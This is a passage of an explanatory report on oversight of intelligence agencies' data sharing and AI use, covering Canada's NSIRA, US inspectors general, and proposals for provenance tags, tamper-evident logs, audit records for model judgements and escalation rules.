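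NSIRA could read both CSIS's requests and the immigration department's answers. Some requests contained so little explanation that the department couldn't properly judge whether the disclosure met the legal test. In spring 2024 the two agencies introduced templates that separate basic requests from more detailed ones, and NSIRA found that this reduced unnecessary data. It also found one case in which CSIS had kept personal information it didn't need. An auditor with access to only one of the two agencies would probably have missed part of this.

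*Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes NSIRA's review of the military's online intelligence work, which came out in November 2026. The armed forces may lawfully collect public information from the internet, but they don't systematically record which approved operation each collection served. Without that record, nobody can check whether analysts kept to their purpose. The military also hadn't evaluated 15 companies that specialise in data about individuals. During the pandemic it had collected personal information about Canadians that its operation didn't directly need, as the Dutch army's LIMC did in the same year. The defence department says it is considering the recommendations.

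NSIRA also investigates complaints, which sometimes reveal faults that a general review would miss. It rejected a complaint from someone who had been refused a top-secret clearance and had to leave the armed forces, but noticed that the risk assessment given to the decision-maker left out information in the person's favour. It upheld part of another complaint, in which the eavesdropping agency had used a job applicant's answers from a security interview to judge suitability for the job, although the applicant had consented only to the security check. It rejected a third complaint but made recommendations on when CSIS should retract or correct information it has given to foreign agencies.

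### The review of AI

In October 2025 NSIRA told the prime minister and 12 other ministers that it was reviewing how departments define, use and govern AI in security work. It sent copies of its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) to the heads of the armed forces and the police, border, tax and food inspection agencies, and warned them that reviewers might inspect some technical systems themselves. NSIRA listed the review as in progress that December.

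The review is meant to set a baseline for later ones, so its first findings will probably cover which tools exist more than how often they are wrong. CJME reported that security agencies had already used AI to translate documents and detect malware. CKOM reported that CSIS planned to try it in early 2026 for transcribing audio and for translating and examining documents.

Short reviews of a single activity may suit software better. NSIRA introduced this kind of review in July 2025, starting with one at CSIS (NSIRA's *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific Canadian Security Intelligence Service* (2025)). A reviewer who spent a week trying out one database might well have found the FBI's unlogged filter.

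### How the agencies responded

NSIRA noted that several agencies answered more promptly and fully in 2024. But it also called inconsistent disclosures "routine", reported resistance to its right of access, and said that departments asked for excessive redactions in every file requested under the access-to-information law. Old computer systems were another obstacle.

The dispute over deletions reached court in October 2025, when the defence department and the armed forces sued to stop NSIRA from publishing a 2023 report on how the military handles its informants. They argue that NSIRA unreasonably refused some of the deletions they wanted (Unpublished's *Armed Forces, DND suing watchdog to block publication of critical report* (2025)). Canadian Lawyer lists a hearing on 22 December 2025 and describes the case as ongoing. David McGuinty was defence minister when the suit began.

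Two months later, NSIRA abandoned a review of CSIS that had already turned up "issues of concern", because the law didn't adequately protect NSIRA's staff (Nardi, 2025, *Intel watchdog cancelled CSIS review because of lack of legal protection*). NSIRA and the parliamentary committee have also asked the prime minister to spare them from budget cuts while the agencies they review are growing (National Post, *Intelligence watchdogs ask Carney to spare them from federal budget cuts*).

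Access to the military's own systems remains a practical problem. In NSIRA's *Review of the Canadian Forces National Counter-Intelligence Unit*, reviewers checked what the department told them through documents and meetings with its experts, and were still working out with the department how to verify such information independently. They had a legal right to all of it, but that right is hard to use without direct access to the systems.

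### When the data came from another country

When an intelligence service shares data, it keeps the right to decide who else may have it. This rule, called originator control or the third-party rule, is the oldest working example of a condition that stays with a record after it moves. If the Dutch service sends the Belgians a name, the Belgians must ask before passing it to the French. The Army's agreement not to share some partners' fingerprints outside the Pentagon, which limited the vetting of Afghan evacuees, worked in a similar way.

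Services can also apply the rule to reviewers, treating an overseer as another outsider who needs the supplier's permission. Even when they don't, the Belgian overseer normally can't discuss the name with the Dutch one, so neither can establish both whether the Dutch collected it lawfully and whether the Belgians used it properly.

In November 2018 the bodies that oversee the services of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned of this gap in a joint statement. Each had examined its own country's exchange of data on suspected foreign fighters, but secrecy laws kept them from comparing their findings. They argued that overseers should be able to discuss data their services have already shared with each other. The argument is strong, since the services have by then decided to trust the other country with the data. In a 2020 ruling on the foreign intelligence service,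 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly told parliament to ensure that the third-party rule can't obstruct independent oversight.

Sweden and the United Kingdom have since joined the group, bringing it to seven countries. NSIRA works with it, mostly on methods of review. Overseers' concerns go beyond privacy; for example, NSIRA urged some Canadian agencies to do more to prevent the information they share from leading to torture (The Canadian Press' *Spy watchdog urges stronger measures* (2026)).

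### Seventy inspectors general and one coordinator

The United States has no equivalent of NSIRA. Its 70 permanent inspectors general work under different laws and have different degrees of independence, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Twelve inspectors general share responsibility for the 18 intelligence agencies. Congress created an inspector general for the intelligence community as a whole in 2010.

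That office has begun a government-wide evaluation of whether departments outside the intelligence community, and some agencies inside it, can oversee intelligence activities. This includes whether their overseers can access classified material and store it safely. The question matters more now that bodies such as the new immigration vetting centre are to use classified records. The evaluation was still under way on 31 March 2026 and had no published findings, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

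The law gives the office "direct access" to everything it needs, but the office says it has no technical access to most records outside the small headquarters of the Director of National Intelligence. It has to ask the agency that holds them, and the people who fetch the records may work for the person under investigation. If two inspectors general can't agree on who should investigate, the law sends the dispute to the director and the head of the affected department, who are among the officials the inspectors general oversee.

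In his *Statement for the Record* to Congress, Inspector General Christopher Fox (2026) describes a contractor who searched 159 people's security files without permission in June 2021. Investigators had to wait 16 months for coordination with the FBI before they could first interview him, and removing him took another 15 months. Fox also reports that in January 2026 his staff asked another inspector general's office whether it was looking into a particular matter. The office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had started its own review eight days earlier.

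Fox wants Congress to give his office criminal investigators, and he naturally chose cases that support the request. His smaller proposal seems more useful for data that crosses agency lines. Under it, inspectors general would have to warn each other of overlapping work and share finished reports by a deadline, and one office would take the lead.

This fragmentation also affects AI. A 2022 law set AI duties for the intelligence agencies and had inspectors general check them department by department. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration of Artificial* (2024) found that the department couldn't meet most of its requirements until the Director of National Intelligence issued policies. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General separately found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's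 intelligence office were in the early stages of using AI. Neither audit traced an AI judgement from one department to another.

### Labels that limit what software may do

Better records would make all these reviewers' work easier. The simplest improvement is a provenance tag on each piece of data, stating its source, the legal authority for collecting it, its permitted uses, any doubts about it and when to delete it. The drone crew's remark about the dust would go in such a tag.

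Software can then control access by purpose. A user states a purpose, and the software checks it against the tags before showing any records. If the software combines records, the result may be used only for purposes that every source allows.

The invented pickup case shows how strict this is. Suppose the Army's photograph could be used only for smuggling inquiries, police could use the vehicle register for any investigation, and the benefits office could use the address only for paying benefits and detecting benefit fraud. No purpose is allowed for all three records, so the program would not produce the score of 71 with an address attached.

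Strictness has a drawback, because the more sources a program combines, the fewer uses remain permitted. The agencies will be tempted to tag everything "law enforcement", which is broad enough to let the score through. A user can also lie about the purpose, so the program should at least require a case number and log it. Canada's rules on bulk data at CSIS, the subject of NSIRA's *Review of Canadian Security Intelligence Service Dataset Regime*, add a human check by admitting only data within approved classes and letting only designated employees work with it.

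The rule should be even stricter for language models. An answer should inherit the tags of every document the model read to produce it, including those it didn't cite, since any of them may have shaped the wording. Tags can't trace what the model learned in training. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that companies can or will remove personal data from their training sets, and suggest that militaries may have to keep their AI separate from commercial models. That would be a large step, since the Pentagon now has agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks.

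### Logs that nobody can quietly change

An ordinary log is a file, and an administrator can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes such editing visible.

1. For each new entry, the program computes a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the entry.
2. The calculation includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so each one depends on everything before it.
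3. If someone later changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one built into entry 501.

An administrator who altered entry 500 could recompute every fingerprint from there onwards, so the agency also has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider each day. An inspector general who holds yesterday's fingerprint can tell whether anyone has rewritten yesterday's log, without having read it. If the program arranges the fingerprints in a tree, it can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million with only about 20 fingerprints. A reviewer could then check one person's case without seeing everyone else's.

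None of this helps if the software never writes the entry, as happened with the FBI's filter. The log also can't show that an entry is true.

### A record for one judgement

In another invented example, an analyst at a fusion centre asks a language model about a warehouse worker in Duluth. The model answers that two agencies suspect him of buying ingredients for a bomb, and a scoring program rates the risk at 29%.

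| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | The model's exact words, and the score of 29% |
| First source | Sheriff's report, 3 March, from tip-line call 4417 |
| Second source | Army base security report, 6 March, from the sheriff's email about call 4417 |
| Authority | State police powers for the first, the Army's power to protect its bases for the second |
| Permitted uses | Preventing an attack, but not traffic stops or job vetting |
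| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions and the scoring program |
| Search | The analyst's name, question and case number, and the 14 documents the model read |
| Reviewer | The duty supervisor, who opened both reports |
| Decision | Stopped on 7 March because both reports come from call 4417 |
| Recipients | State patrol and an FBI task force, both told on 7 March |

The supervisor sees the same call number in two rows and realises that one tip was counted twice. Counting it once lowers the score from 29% to about 2%. A program without AI could make the same correction by grouping reports by origin before calculating the score. The list of 14 documents also lets the supervisor see whether the model read relevant evidence and left it out, such as a receipt showing that the man bought fertiliser for a community garden.

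If the informant phoned the sheriff and the Army separately, each call gets its own number, so the record doesn't show that both came from the same person. To detect this, both agencies would need a common code for the informant, whose identity is usually what they most want to hide. They could compare hashes of the caller's phone number, but there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the one that matches. The hash would have to include a secret key, held by someone both agencies trust, such as a joint inspector general. This method would still miss an informant who used a different phone for each call.

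### Unread logs, lost tags and a list of suspects

The German joint counter-terrorism database had about 7.7 million log entries when the Constitutional Court examined it. At ten seconds each, reading them would take one person more than 21,000 hours, or over ten working years. Reviewers therefore take samples. If 1% of entries are improper, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If one in 10,000 is improper, the sample needs about 30,000 entries for the same chance.

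Deliberate snooping is rare enough to fall in the second group, so software should look for warning signs, such as searches that lack a case number or target an officer's own relatives. Someone still has to act on what it finds. Inspectors general in US cabinet departments are completing fewer audits and investigations as their staff shrink, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). A whistleblower exposed the California officer who looked up his employees on the police network.

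Tags are most likely to disappear in summaries. A program can attach the strictest tags to everything a model writes, but an analyst who reads the summary and types a new report from memory leaves them out, as does anyone who passes on the gist by phone. Agencies can require analysts to copy the tags, but people tend to forget such rules when they are in a hurry.

Logs are also dangerous to keep. A foreign service that obtained a list of everyone the FBI has searched for would learn which of its spies are under suspicion, and anyone who broke in could identify journalists' sources. A name deleted from a file after 90 days can also remain in the log of who looked at it. Agencies can encrypt the entries so that unlocking them takes two people, one from outside the agency. They can also delete a name but keep its cryptographic hash, which reviewers can still use to check that nobody changed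 the rest of the log. Each of these measures makes review slower.

### What an escalation rule needs

A good record helps only if somebody can act on it. The supervisor in Duluth could because the rules gave her several things at once, each of which already exists somewhere.

| Requirement | Closest existing version | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named official | The FBI's deputy director, for sensitive searches | The FBI keeps no record of refusals |
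| Access to the underlying data | NSIRA's right to see everything except cabinet confidences | NSIRA can only recommend |
| Power to suspend | Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | Rules on planned activities, not on a judgement about one person |
| A deadline | The FBI's two-hour reply on evacuees' passenger lists | Only as good as the details other agencies sent |
| A duty to notify recipients | Part 23, on corrections to criminal intelligence files | Doesn't cover tips or bought data |

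The official should not work for the unit that wants the result, and should have to record both approvals and refusals. The rule must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. In the Dutch army's case, officials kept postponing, and LIMC carried on by default for months. If the judgement lapsed automatically after, say, 48 hours, the people who want to use it would have a reason to press the official for a decision.

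An automatic lapse could also take a real warning off the screen, so the rule needs an emergency exception. Police should be able to act on an unreviewed judgement if someone's life is in immediate danger, then explain themselves afterwards.

A suspension has to apply to copies too. A fusion centre supervisor can't order the FBI to delete anything, so before exchanging data, agencies would have to agree to honour each other's suspensions. The supervisor could then use the list of recipients to see whom to call. ICE had no such list for its Medicaid file and kept finding copies.

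An official can review challenges individually only when there are few enough of them. Minnesota's fusion centre answered 1,452 requests in 2025, and if people challenged one answer in 20, a single official would have about 70 cases to review a year. Nobody could review challenges individually for a file of 1.28 million people. For judgements on that scale, the official needs the power to suspend the whole program when a sample shows too many errors.

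### The warrant bill and the privacy report

The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would put some of this into law for Section 702 messages. According to *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), which the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in support of the bill, FBI agents could still check whether an American appears in the messages but would need a warrant to read them. When there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, agents could read the messages first and justify doing so within 14 days to the surveillance court and committees of Congress. The bill would also stop agencies from buying data from brokers to avoid a warrant.

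That provides an outside decision-maker, a deadline and an emergency exception, and a judge is more independent than any supervisor. But these provisions govern only who may open the messages. If a judge let an agent read the Ohio accountant's mail and a model then summarised it wrongly, the warrant would still be valid. The agency would need its own rule for stopping the summary and notifying its recipients.

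In March 2026, the GAO found that the AI guidance the White House budget office gives federal agencies doesn't adequately address eight of ten privacy challenges, according to the Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critical commentary on the administration. The challenges in the GAO's report include AI that combines data to infer things no record contains, decisions that people don't know about, and false outputs. The GAO recommended that the budget office fix the gaps.

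The commentary's best example is an older case involving a formula, not a language model. Idaho used software to set care budgets for people on Medicaid and cut some budgets by as much as 35%. Officials called the formula a trade secret until a federal court made the state hand it over. An escalation official therefore needs the right to see how the supplier's software works, as well as access to the underlying data. An agency can write that right into the purchase contract, but will find it much harder to get afterwards.

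Better guidance would reach many agencies at once, including those that will never face a warrant rule. It would also matter for the military, because NSPM-11 tells officials to follow the civilian AI rules where appropriate, so gaps in those rules may carry over. But the budget office can instruct only the federal government, so its guidance would not require a county sheriff who had received the Duluth score to delete it.
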